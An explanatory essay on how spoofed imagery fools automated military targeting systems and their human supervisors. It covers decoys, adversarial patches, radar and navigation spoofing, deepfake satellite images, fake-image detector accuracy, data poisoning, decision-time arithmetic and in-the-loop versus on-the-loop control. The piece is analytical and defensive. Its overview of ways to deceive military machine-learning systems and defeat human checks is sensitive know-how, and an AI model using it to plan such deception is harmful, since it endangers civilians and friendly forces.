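# Why human supervisors miss spoofed imagery in weapon systems, and how trust in automation shapes their response

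## Automated targeting and the person who supervises it

Automated targeting uses software and sensor data to find, identify or attack military targets. The software may run inside a weapon, such as an air-defence battery that tracks incoming missiles and launches interceptors at them, or on an analyst's workstation, where it sorts through satellite images and intercepted messages and proposes targets. Armed forces have used automated air defences since at least the 1980s, but software that proposes targets is newer. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects of all kinds in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which covers a review by the US Government Accountability Office. The reviewers surveyed officials from ten of those projects, some of which identify battlefield targets automatically.

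Most of these systems have a human supervisor, who either approves each attack or watches and can call it off. Militaries count on that person to catch the machine's mistakes, which have very different causes. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, groups them all under "failure", including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, lost communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys.

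Spoofing means deliberately feeding a sensor or data system a false signal or image so that it reports something untrue. An ordinary system error is unintentional, as when radar software mistakes a flock of birds for a drone. Stale data was once accurate, like a database entry for a barracks that has since become a clinic. The difference matters a good deal to the supervisor because only a spoofer can choose when the false signal appears and shape it to match what the supervisor expects to see. Public evidence of spoofing in live targeting is scarce, so much of what researchers know about supervisors comes from the other two kinds of mistake, and that research may understate how hard a deliberate deception is to catch.

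### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is a single attack on a target. Take a radar-guided battery that defends an airfield, with one unknown object approaching.

1. Sensing. The radar sends out pulses and receives echoes. Nobody intervenes here, though someone chose earlier where to point the radar and how to set it.
2. Detection. Software separates a real object from clutter such as rain, and puts a mark on the display. An operator can query a mark but has no way to query an object that never appears.
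3. Classification. The object gets a label: friend, unknown or hostile. The evidence is its position, speed and electronic emissions, and its answer to an "identification friend or foe" query, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An operator can assign the label by hand, or change the one that the software assigned.
4. Tracking. Software joins successive detections into a path, called a track. Where several sensors cover the same sky, sensor fusion combines their data into one track. The operator can compare the track with flight plans or ask another unit what it sees.
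5. Recommendation. Software ranks the threats and proposes which to engage. The operator can reorder the list or ignore it.
6. Approval. A person accepts the recommendation, rejects it or asks for more information. In some modes the system skips this step.
7. Firing. The interceptor leaves. Some weapons let a person abort them in flight, and others do not.
8. Assessment. The crew works out what the missile hit. This comes too late for the first target but perhaps in time to spare a second.

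The order is less strict in practice. The software has to track an object for a few seconds before it can measure its speed, and it may revise the object's label as tracking continues.

The decision window is the time between the recommendation and the last moment a person can change the outcome. A corrective action is anything the person does in that window to prevent or limit harm from a system error: withholding approval, aborting, overriding, changing mode or switching the system off. The false input may already have passed through five steps before the window opens. If the echo at step 1 was false, every later step can work as designed and still produce a hostile label, a smooth track and a high place on the list.

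### Weapons, recommendations and reports

A supervisor's chances depend heavily on the kind of system that stands between the sensor and the decision.

Air-defence systems come closest to acting alone. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes nearly identical sets of operating modes for two American systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. In the least automated mode, the operator labels every track. In the next, the software labels them. In the third, the software also identifies the threatening tracks, and the operator fires. In the most automated mode, the system fires at anything that meets preset parameters unless a person stops it. A crew using the same equipment can therefore have very different jobs from one day to the next, depending on the mode.

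A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an identification, target or action for a person to accept or reject. It does not fire weapons itself. Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best-known American example. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which analysts ask such a system for targets in their area. The system combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite imagery of concealed vehicles, and social media posts from civilians who have noticed unusual military movement. It produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. On learning that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The available munition has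 a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

People make every choice in that story, but the list existed before any of them looked at it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems narrow the decision before a human is involved, and they name spoofed sensor data as one way to corrupt the list. Their evidence for the technical failures comes from experiments with advanced AI models. They call the effect on military operations plausible, which is a fair reading of that evidence. They also point out a gap in the Pentagon's directive, which covers weapons but not systems that only make recommendations.

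An intelligence product reaches the commander as a report, which might be a single sentence stating that a certain building is a headquarters, with or without an image. Software may have helped produce the report, and the commander may not know this. Stale data is a particular danger because a report can sit in a database for years. The commander may have hours or days to question the report but sees almost none of the raw evidence, whereas the battery operator sees live sensor data but may have only seconds to assess it.

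### In the loop and on the loop

A weapon system with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each engagement, whereas one with a human on the loop proceeds unless a person stops it. If the supervisor does nothing, only the second system fires.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the official American categories. A human is in the loop for a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon has a human on the loop. A weapon that selects and engages targets with no further intervention leaves the human out of the loop.

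Real systems fit these categories poorly. The manufacturer Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target. That operator is in the loop by choice of procedure, since the drone could operate without one.

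The term "in the loop" can also overstate a person's control. Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous because an operator chooses the target before launch, but after launch the missile homes in by itself. Just Security describes a harder, hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that its reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive leaves it unclear whether the original approval still covers each tank that the drones then find.

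American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean manual control. Officials and commentators often cite a rule requiring a human in the loop, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no such rule exists. Practice may also be shifting. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. The revision presents human-in-the-loop systems as current practice and "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as a future development. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is about the present, so it can be true alongside the doctrine's description of future systems.

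### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system. The authorities prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters based on its figures, and found it easier to believe that hundreds of them had stolen money than that the software was wrong.

A related problem is complacency, in which people check a system less when it has usually been right. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot and reported in an email that he had grown so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in messages and calls. He missed them because he had stopped watching the road, not because the car had malfunctioned.

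Automation bias leads to two types of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had been watching a film, did not step in. He had also ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, so the crash was not purely the result of an omission error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. A battery operator commits one by approving a shot at a returning friendly jet because the display labels it a missile. The result is fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

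Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects automated advice despite evidence that it should be followed. Suppose the battery has given three false alarms this week but still identifies missiles far better than its crew can by eye. The crew dismisses a fourth alarm, which turns out to be real.

Calibrated trust lies between these and matches how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand. If a classifier is right 98 times in 100 in clear weather and 70 times in 100 in a dust storm, an operator with calibrated trust readily accepts its labels in clear weather and checks them in the storm. To do this, the operator needs up-to-date knowledge of how the system performs, which someone has to collect. Three of the ten officials in the survey that KJZZ reports did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Spoofing makes the problem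 worse, because a track record built up without an opponent interfering is little help in predicting how the system will perform when one does. None of the case studies that Kahn and colleagues present involves deception; they concern ordinary error, poor design, and people who misunderstood or misread their equipment.

### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Engaging the wrong target can cause accidental escalation, in which a conflict starts or grows through a mistake or malfunction rather than a decision. For example, an air-defence battery might shoot down a neighbouring country's transport plane after mistaking it for a missile, and the neighbour might retaliate.

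Inadvertent escalation begins with an intentional act whose effect the attacker failed to foresee. For example, an air force destroys a radar to protect its bombers, but the radar also fed the other side's nuclear warning network, so the other side takes the strike as the start of a nuclear attack. Better target identification would not have helped, because the air force hit the radar it meant to hit and had identified it correctly.

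A strike that a commander approves because of a spoofed image counts as an accident. It can look like a borderline case because the commander meant to fire, but the intended target did not exist and the commander never decided to attack what was actually there.

### What an operator needs in order to correct an error

In the battery example, the approaching object might be a false echo, or an airliner disguised by a false signal. To correct the error, the operator needs a visible sign of it, time, a reason to doubt the system, and a way to stop it. The following sections cover these in turn.

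A supervisor can notice spoofing only if a sign of it appears on the screen, such as a track that moves in a way no aircraft could or two sensors that disagree. If the software merges the sensor data into one track before displaying it, the disagreement may disappear. The Department of Defense requires interfaces to give operators "transparent feedback on system status", which helps when a component breaks. But a radar that receives a well-made false signal is still working properly, so its status display will show no fault.

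The operator needs enough time to notice the sign, interpret it and act. The official definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But no definition can establish whether a particular operator facing a particular missile has enough time, because that depends on the seconds and distances involved.

Without a separate reason to doubt the system, an operator may look directly at a sign of spoofing on the display, such as an odd track, and not question it. That reason could be a warning that someone is spoofing signals in the area, training that included false tracks, or a memory of the last time the system was wrong.

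Finally, the operator needs a working control and the authority to use it. An operator in the loop can easily refuse approval, but one on the loop must find and give the right command. After launch, an abort works only if the missile accepts it. The operator also knows that switching off the battery during a real attack would leave the airfield undefended.

The operator needs all four. In a hypothetical case where an operator has an 80% chance of having each one, given the ones before it, the chance of having all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A supervisor who is fairly well placed at every stage can therefore still miss more errors than they catch.

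## How false imagery enters the system and what the operator sees

A falsehood can enter through the scene in front of the sensor, the signal the sensor receives, the image file it produces, or the model that interprets the image. Where the falsehood enters largely determines whether it fools the software, the person or both, and therefore whether a supervisor could catch it by looking again.

### The scene

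The oldest deceptions change what is physically there, either by adding fake targets (decoys) or by hiding real ones (camouflage). In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden replicas of its American HIMARS rocket launchers, and that these had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. Russian drones had filmed the replicas and passed on their locations. The figure came from Ukrainian officials, so it may be too high. A good decoy fools both people and software, because both judge a target by its appearance.

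An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it, often without a person noticing anything odd. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, cites a 3D-printed turtle that people still recognize as a turtle but that image software classified as a rifle because of its surface pattern. Researchers testing attacks on aerial cameras have mostly used printed patterns placed on or near a vehicle. The software may then fail to detect the vehicle, although a person can still see both it and the strange pattern.

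Only the software misreads these images, so a person who sees them can correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues imagine a near future in which software screens all incoming imagery, people have time to view only a small share of it, and analysts confirm what the software finds. An analyst could then reject the "rifle", but would never receive the image of a vehicle that the software had missed.

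### The signal

Other deceptions corrupt what the sensor receives rather than changing the scene itself. Synthetic aperture radar, which many satellites and aircraft carry, sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into an image. Unlike a camera, it works at night and through cloud. Zhang and colleagues write that a hostile transmitter could add false information anywhere in such an image and fool both software and people. They did not test this, but the reasoning is sound because the analyst's picture comes from the same echoes as the software's, and the analyst has no more accurate version to compare it with.

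False satellite-navigation signals can give a drone the wrong position, so that it sends back a genuine photograph of one building with the coordinates of another. The analyst may study the photograph for an hour and find nothing wrong, because the error is in the coordinates. Only someone who knows the place or compares the picture with a map is likely to notice.

Ship tracking has the same weakness. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and software draws the broadcasts as tracks on a map. In June 2021 USNI News reported that public tracking data showed two NATO warships, HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen, approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa, well over a hundred miles away. Someone had deliberately falsified the tracks, though in a public tracking system rather than in a weapon's own data. A person watching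 the map saw only what the software had drawn from the false data, and so had no extra information with which to detect the error.

### The image file

An adversary can also alter or invent an image after the sensing stage. The University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021) describes an early demonstration in which researchers applied the visual patterns of Beijing to a map of a Tacoma neighbourhood.

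Several studies, most of them small, have tested whether people can spot such fakes. In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann, 2024), four untrained people labeled 836 overhead images as real or fake. Fakes from the two best methods passed as real 57% and 55% of the time, and those from the weakest method 33% of the time. The raters also called a quarter of the real images fake. Overall they were right about 58% of the time, while labeling every image fake would have scored 75%, because three-quarters of the images were fake.

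*Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (2024) is a much larger study but measures something slightly different. Its 447 online participants rated the realism of nuclear power plant images from 1 to 5. Real images averaged 3.75 and the best synthetic set averaged 3.50. When the researchers made the generators follow a particular site layout, the averages fell to between 2.29 and 3.02. This is mildly reassuring because a deceiver usually needs to show a specific building in a specific place. But both studies used Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, and newer generators probably produce better fakes.

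Expertise may not help much with radar images. *HuiYanEarth-SAR* (2026) presents a generator of synthetic radar imagery and tests it on professional interpreters, who took about 35% of its fakes for real and 33% of the real images for fake. Only two interpreters took part, and each session contained 12 images. If each did one session, these percentages are based on about a dozen fakes and six real images. The generator's developers also conducted the test.

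People can sometimes notice what software misses. In *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026), 21 of 30 people judged a satellite image with artificial cloud or haze to be artificial, while AI models cast 19 votes for artificial and 18 for natural. But the test used only one image, so some of those 21 people may have been suspicious of any cloud. With ordinary pictures, people do barely better than chance. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people told real pictures from AI-generated ones with 54% accuracy, taking about seven seconds over each. They knew to look for fakes, whereas an operator usually has no such warning.

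Automated detectors score much higher, at least on the kinds of fake they have trained on. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) reports 95% accuracy for one detector and 87% for another. The test images came from the same two datasets as the training images, and older generators had made the fakes. The weaker detector sometimes mistook real images of deserts and cloudy ocean for fakes because they contain so little detail.

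In *GDD* (2026), Arndt, Dias and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States trained five detectors on one collection of images, then tested them on fakes from generators not represented in it. In the hardest version of the test, the real images also came from new sources, with different sensors and processing.

| Detector | Familiar generators and sources | New generators | New generators and new sources |
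|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

A detector learns the small flaws that particular generators leave in images and the look of the real images in its training set, so its accuracy falls when either changes. In the hardest test, Co-SPY misclassified 46% of the real images as fake. In a separate comparison, AIDE scored 100% on the dataset it was trained on and 41% on another, which is worse than guessing.

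Even DINOv3-sup, which had the best result in the last column, would be awkward to use. It caught 72% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of the real images. Among 1,000 images that include ten fakes, it would catch about seven and raise about 69 false alarms, so an analyst who checked every alarm would find a real image about nine times out of ten.

Programs that look for a small alteration inside a real image show the same weakness. Arndt and colleagues measured how closely the area a program marked matched the area that had been altered, with 1 as a perfect match. The program scored 0.80 after training on similar alterations and 0.27 after training on a different dataset. Methods built for ordinary photographs also often do badly on satellite images. Abady, Cannas and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Overview on the Generation and Detection* that satellite images differ from photographs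 in content and in how they are made. Many consist of long strips that software has stitched together and corrected, and they may record infrared light as well as visible colours.

A convincing fake can therefore fool both the analyst and a fake-detector. It will probably fool the targeting software as well, because a program trained to find tanks does not check whether the image is authentic. The radar generator's developers found that adding its fakes to the training data made four scene classifiers more accurate, by roughly two to four percentage points. This suggests that the fakes resemble real images in the features classifiers use. The remaining safeguard is to check where the file came from, which does not depend on how the image looks.

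### The model

Data poisoning can cause a model to misread a genuine image. Someone tampers with the examples from which the model learns, so that it later misreads certain inputs. A person who looked at the image would see what was really there, but a poisoned model may perform normally on everything else, and that good record gives the operator a reason not to look. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, a programme description from the Pentagon's research agency, says that researchers have confirmed the theoretical risk of poisoning, and that tests of such attacks usually take place in far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers.

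### Why looking harder often fails

A second look works when the picture is accurate but the software has misread it. An analyst can overrule the "rifle" label because the photograph clearly shows a turtle. With a false echo, studying the same picture longer only reveals more false detail. A good decoy poses the same problem unless a closer or different sensor exposes it. Synthetic images may contain visible flaws, but the tests on people suggest that untrained viewers often miss them.

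Many operators never see the image. An air-defence display shows a symbol for each track, and targeting software may show a label and a percentage. If the screen shows "rifle, 94%" without the photograph, the operator cannot judge the image by eye, which was their one advantage over the software, and studying the display for longer will not help.

The percentage is easy to misread as a measure of how well the software understands the object. A common type of classifier gives each category it knows a raw score, *z*, and converts the scores into percentages with this formula:

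$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier's percentages have to add up to 100, and often there is no category for "something else". Suppose a classifier can label objects only as missile launchers, lorries or buses, and its camera passes over a combine harvester. If the raw scores are 4, 1 and 0, the classifier reports a missile launcher with 94% confidence. The figure means that the harvester looks more like a launcher than like a lorry or a bus. The operator can't tell from it that the classifier was never trained on harvesters.

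Other systems score each category separately, so the figures need not add up to 100, but the scores still measure how closely the object resembles what the model has learned. Engineers can adjust the scores until labels marked 94% are right 94 times in 100. This accuracy holds only for images like the ones they used to check it, and deceivers have good reason to supply a different kind. The score is even less useful as a warning against an adversarial example, because the attacker designed the input to change it.

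A system can mislabel objects even when no enemy is trying to fool it, as one model in Zhang and colleagues' trials often did when it labelled a Jeep as a building. This was ordinary system error caused by gaps in training. No model in the trials had a category for Jeeps, and two of the three were not designed for desert scenes.

### When several sources repeat one falsehood

Sensor fusion should expose many of these errors. Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a defence against adversarial attacks, and in their scenario the software checks camera images against radar and intercepted signals. A vehicle that a printed pattern hides from the camera might still show up on radar. This works only if whatever corrupts one source does not affect the others.

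Sources that appear independent often share an origin. Suppose someone broadcasts a false position for a warship, and a public tracking site displays it. A navy's database copies the position, and an analyst cites the database in a report. An image-recognition program, which uses reported ship positions to help identify unclear shapes, labels a blur on a radar image as the same warship. The commander's screen now shows a ship confirmed by tracking data, an intelligence report and radar. All three confirmations depend on the same false broadcast, but software that treats them as independent will assign a higher confidence with each one. Outdated information can also appear to have several confirmations when multiple databases copy one old entry.

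A physical decoy can also mislead truly separate sensors if it resembles the real target on each one. The fused track may then show no disagreement for the operator to investigate.

A useful check therefore has to come from a source independent of the one being checked. In the Odesa case, the webcams settled the matter because they showed the ships themselves and did not rely on the ships' broadcasts. Three more tracking websites would have added nothing if they all drew on the same data. An operator can tell whether sources are independent only if the display shows where each one got its information, which a single merged symbol does not show.

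### Whether laboratory attacks work outdoors

Much of the concern about adversarial examples comes from experiments in which researchers edited image files directly. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than this research implies. They filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patterns on it, and ran the footage through three detection models. When they added the patterns digitally, all three models' detection rates fell to nearly zero. In the real footage, the patterns interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. The team estimates that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

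Hiding a vehicle is even harder on video. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a pattern worked in 99% of frames, the software would identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to follow it. This estimate is too optimistic about tracking if the software's misses come in runs, which they may well do because consecutive frames show the vehicle from nearly the same angle.

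Their simulated radar experiment also favours the defender. Bright false reflections over vehicles cut a detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%. But retraining takes time, and the defender first has to discover that something is wrong.

Later work supports the point about distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that a detector's average precision against printed patterns recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also says that attacks described in academic papers may fail in real situations, and that an attacker who already has network access can often do more with an ordinary cyberattack on the AI system. If so, corrupted files and models are a greater concern than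 patterned vehicles.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) is the best recent response to the RAND trial, in which the effect of printed patterns had faded at about 30 metres. It reports results for patterns filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. They reduced the detector's average confidence that a vehicle was present to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the vehicle, the light and the placement of the pattern. The patterns had some effect in sun and shade, and on both moving and parked cars.

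How much this matters depends on the score an object needs before the software reports it. Suppose the software normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5. If the score falls to 20% of normal, it is 0.18 and the car disappears from the results. If it falls only to 75% of normal, it is still 0.68 and the operator sees the car as usual.

There are other reasons for caution. The tests used three cars and one fairly old detector, and assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector. In the paper's digital tests, a random pattern on the vehicle cut the detector's confidence by 29%, compared with 73% for a designed one, so part of the effect may come from covering the car. The outdoor results include no random pattern for comparison. The paper also credits the outdoor results to an earlier publication, so they may be older than the paper's date suggests. The arrangement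 that worked best in the digital tests did worse outdoors, broadly as the sceptics would predict.

Together, the trials suggest that 100 feet is not a fixed limit and that low-flying drones may be vulnerable. They provide little evidence about aircraft at 25,000 feet, the height Zhang and colleagues use for a realistic comparison. That is more than a hundred times higher than the cameras in the 2026 paper.

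The sceptical case is also narrower than it might seem, because Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide a real target and left attempts to create a false one for later research. Their results are relevant to omission errors but do not show that commission errors, such as firing at something that is not there, are unlikely. According to the report, simpler deceptions are often cheaper and more effective than adversarial patterns, and Ukraine's wooden launchers are a good example.

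According to DARPA, no one has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The agency is assembling a team to assess those risks by attacking American systems. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the team will have to consider effects on several sensors at once. The test vehicles include a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras, and a ground vehicle that also measures distance by laser. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers had not fully explored how an adversary might combine different kinds of attack.

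## How much time an operator has to notice and stop an error

An independent check can expose a false track, but it helps only if the answer arrives while the operator can still act. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, check it, decide what to do and send a command, and the system then takes some time to obey. A correction succeeds only if all of this fits inside the decision window, *W*:

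$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{command}} + t_{\text{system}} < W$$

Because the terms add up, one slow step can use up the whole window, however fast the others are.

### A worked example

The numbers are illustrative. The airfield battery's radar detects an object 40 km away, closing at 800 metres per second, so it will arrive in 50 seconds. The software needs 10 seconds to classify it, and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it. That leaves the operator 20 seconds. A real crew would have less time because it would want to hit the object well before it reached the airfield.

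Suppose the operator suspects a false track and asks a neighbouring unit whether its radar shows the same object. If the reply takes 45 seconds, it arrives 25 seconds after the last moment to fire and five seconds after the object was due to hit. Being able to abort the interceptor in flight would not help, because its flight would be over by then. The operator's radar would have to detect the object at more than 60 km for the reply to arrive in time.

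A spoofer can choose where a false object first appears. If it appears at 30 km, the operator has 7.5 seconds, and at 24 km the operator has no time. A late appearance is not suspicious in itself, because a real missile flying low can also stay out of the radar's view until it is close.

If the imagery is spoofed and nothing is there, the deadline is false too. The operator could safely wait for the neighbouring unit's reply but has no way of knowing that.

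### How long people take

Few public records give the time a person took to catch an error in a weapon. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes one such case from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. The crew of an American F-15E was using a bomb's infrared camera to steer it towards coordinates that headquarters had supplied for an enemy radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field.

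The crew therefore needed about nine seconds to recognize the mistake, decide what to do and act. It was unusually well placed to do so because it was already watching a live image of one target and steering the weapon by hand. The mistake also seems to have been an ordinary targeting error, and the camera showed the scene accurately.

People take much longer to find a fault when their instruments don't show it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a repair tag covered the indicator light for a cooling valve, and the operators took eight minutes to discover that the valve was closed. They took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a second valve, whose indicator had failed, was stuck open. The crew of Apollo 13 and the engineers on the ground needed 17 minutes to find the source of their strange readings. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 recognized in 11 seconds that they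 had lost their airspeed readings, but went on misunderstanding the aircraft until it crashed. These were all accidents and equipment faults, but a well-made false signal probably resembles the failed indicator more than the church steeple, since the operator has no reason to look beyond the display.

Research on drivers who take back control from automated cars suggests a minimum time that an operator needs. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a post by an American advocacy group, reports that drivers with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and that time beyond about seven seconds helps little. ARI uses these figures to argue for a five-second legal minimum before lethal engagements. But a driver who looks up sees the actual road, while a battery operator sees a display. If the display is false, seven seconds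 may be enough to understand what it shows but not to notice the error.

Delayed data also leaves an operator less time to notice and stop an error. ARI cites research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made it significantly harder to tell friend from enemy. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 km in that time.

In the worked example, an operator as quick as the F-15E crew would have 11 seconds left for checking, which is enough time to glance at a second display but not to wait for the other unit. Time pressure is therefore more harmful when the error is deliberate, because an operator often needs an outside check to detect a spoofed track but may not need one to catch an ordinary mislabelling.

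### Harm before a stop

If a system keeps firing until someone stops it, the number of wrong engagements is roughly the firing rate times the delay in stopping:

$$N = r \times d$$

If a battery is firing in error every five seconds and takes 30 seconds to stop, it will make about six wrong engagements, unless it runs out of interceptors or targets first. Weapons can also do harm without firing. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The Coast Guard had to rescue the captain. Hehir campaigns for limits on such weapons, and the example involves a loss of control, not spoofing.

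Scharre calls the harm a system can do before a person corrects it its "damage potential". It depends on the task and setting, the delay before correction, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition and the area the weapon can reach. He compares four weapons that could use the same sensor to find enemy radars, and supposes that the sensor mistakes friendly or civilian objects for targets:

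- The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. If it goes wrong, the operator can stop launching more.
- The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into the first radar it finds. It can hit only one wrong target, but the operator may be unable to recall it.
- A hypothetical drone that asks for approval could search just as widely, but a person would see each proposed target before it fired.
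- A hypothetical drone that needs no approval could go on attacking wrong targets until it had used all its missiles.

The flaw is the same in each case, so the harm depends on how far the weapon can act on it before someone intervenes.

The harm grows again when many weapons share the flaw, because an input that fools one system will probably fool others running the same software. If the same false signal reached 20 batteries like the one above, six wrong engagements would become 120. Scharre contrasts this with human error, where one person's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

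That contrast is weaker when the input is false, because a thousand operators with the same training might well draw the same wrong conclusion from the same convincing symbol. Their advantage would come after the first shots, when some of them noticed that the results made no sense and told the others.

Scharre also argues that failures will eventually happen. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which is about complex systems where one failure quickly sets off another. Testing can't cover every combination of events, and rare failures add up. If a weapon has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly attacking each friendly aircraft it encounters, a million encounters will produce about 100 wrong attacks. This calculation suits ordinary errors, but a spoofer who finds an input that works can reuse it.

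Scharre proposes keeping a person in the loop who, like a circuit breaker, can stop the weapon between one engagement and the next. He accepts that this person may not notice a fault until after the first wrong shot, and that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a person. His argument depends on how much damage follows a failure. It holds up well from the second shot onwards, but the person in the loop may not protect the first target.

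The stop command also has to reach the weapon. Crews on ships and at bases have wired controls and can disable a weapon by hand. A remote supervisor depends on a communications link, which adds delay and may fail. Designers must therefore decide in advance whether a weapon that loses contact stops or carries on.

### When silence means fire

Engineers call the in-the-loop arrangement "management by consent" and the on-the-loop one "management by exception". An operator who hesitates gets opposite results from them. Suppose the operator is still checking when the window closes:

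| What the track really is | System needs approval | System fires unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly aircraft | The battery holds fire | The battery fires on the aircraft |
| An enemy missile | The missile gets through | The battery fires at the missile |

Neither default is always safer. If *p* is the chance that the target is wrong, firing by default does less expected harm when

$$p \times C_{\text{wrong shot}} < (1 - p) \times C_{\text{missed attack}}$$

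where *C* is the harm from each mistake, assuming that the interceptor works. If both mistakes are equally bad, firing is better whenever *p* is below 50%. If the object might be an airliner, and shooting it down would be nine times as bad as letting a missile through, the threshold falls to 10%. Spoofing raises *p*, and a crew that does not know about the spoofing will go on using the old value.

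An operator who wants to veto an engagement must also act quickly. In automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence system gave operators about 15 seconds to reject an engagement. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, consider this too short to check the target by other means.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an experiment in which the same three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directly compared levels of automation. Each participant supervised four simulated armed drones that had to destroy a set of targets in limited time. The veto arrangement gave the best performance on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target by mistake. The experiment tested workload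 and automation, not deception, but it shows that average performance is a poor guide here, because a system can finish more of its mission on time and still make more of the mistakes that matter most.

JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay from a NATO-linked air power centre, favours operator approval because it keeps operators actively involved, except when there is almost no time left. Some very fast systems still leave time for approval. Scharre describes C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Its software tracks the incoming round and marks a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button. This works because the person has only two narrow checks to make, but a convincing false track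 of a mortar round would probably pass both.

According to Scharre, at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can be set to fire unless a person intervenes. They usually have this setting because many missiles may arrive at once, and approving each shot would take too long.

### One operator, many systems

If four tracks arrived together in the worked example, the operator would have five seconds for each. If grasping each one took three seconds, the lower limit from the driving research, two seconds would remain to judge it. An opponent can therefore harm the defence by adding false tracks, even if the operator would recognize every one as false, because checking them leaves less time for the real ones.

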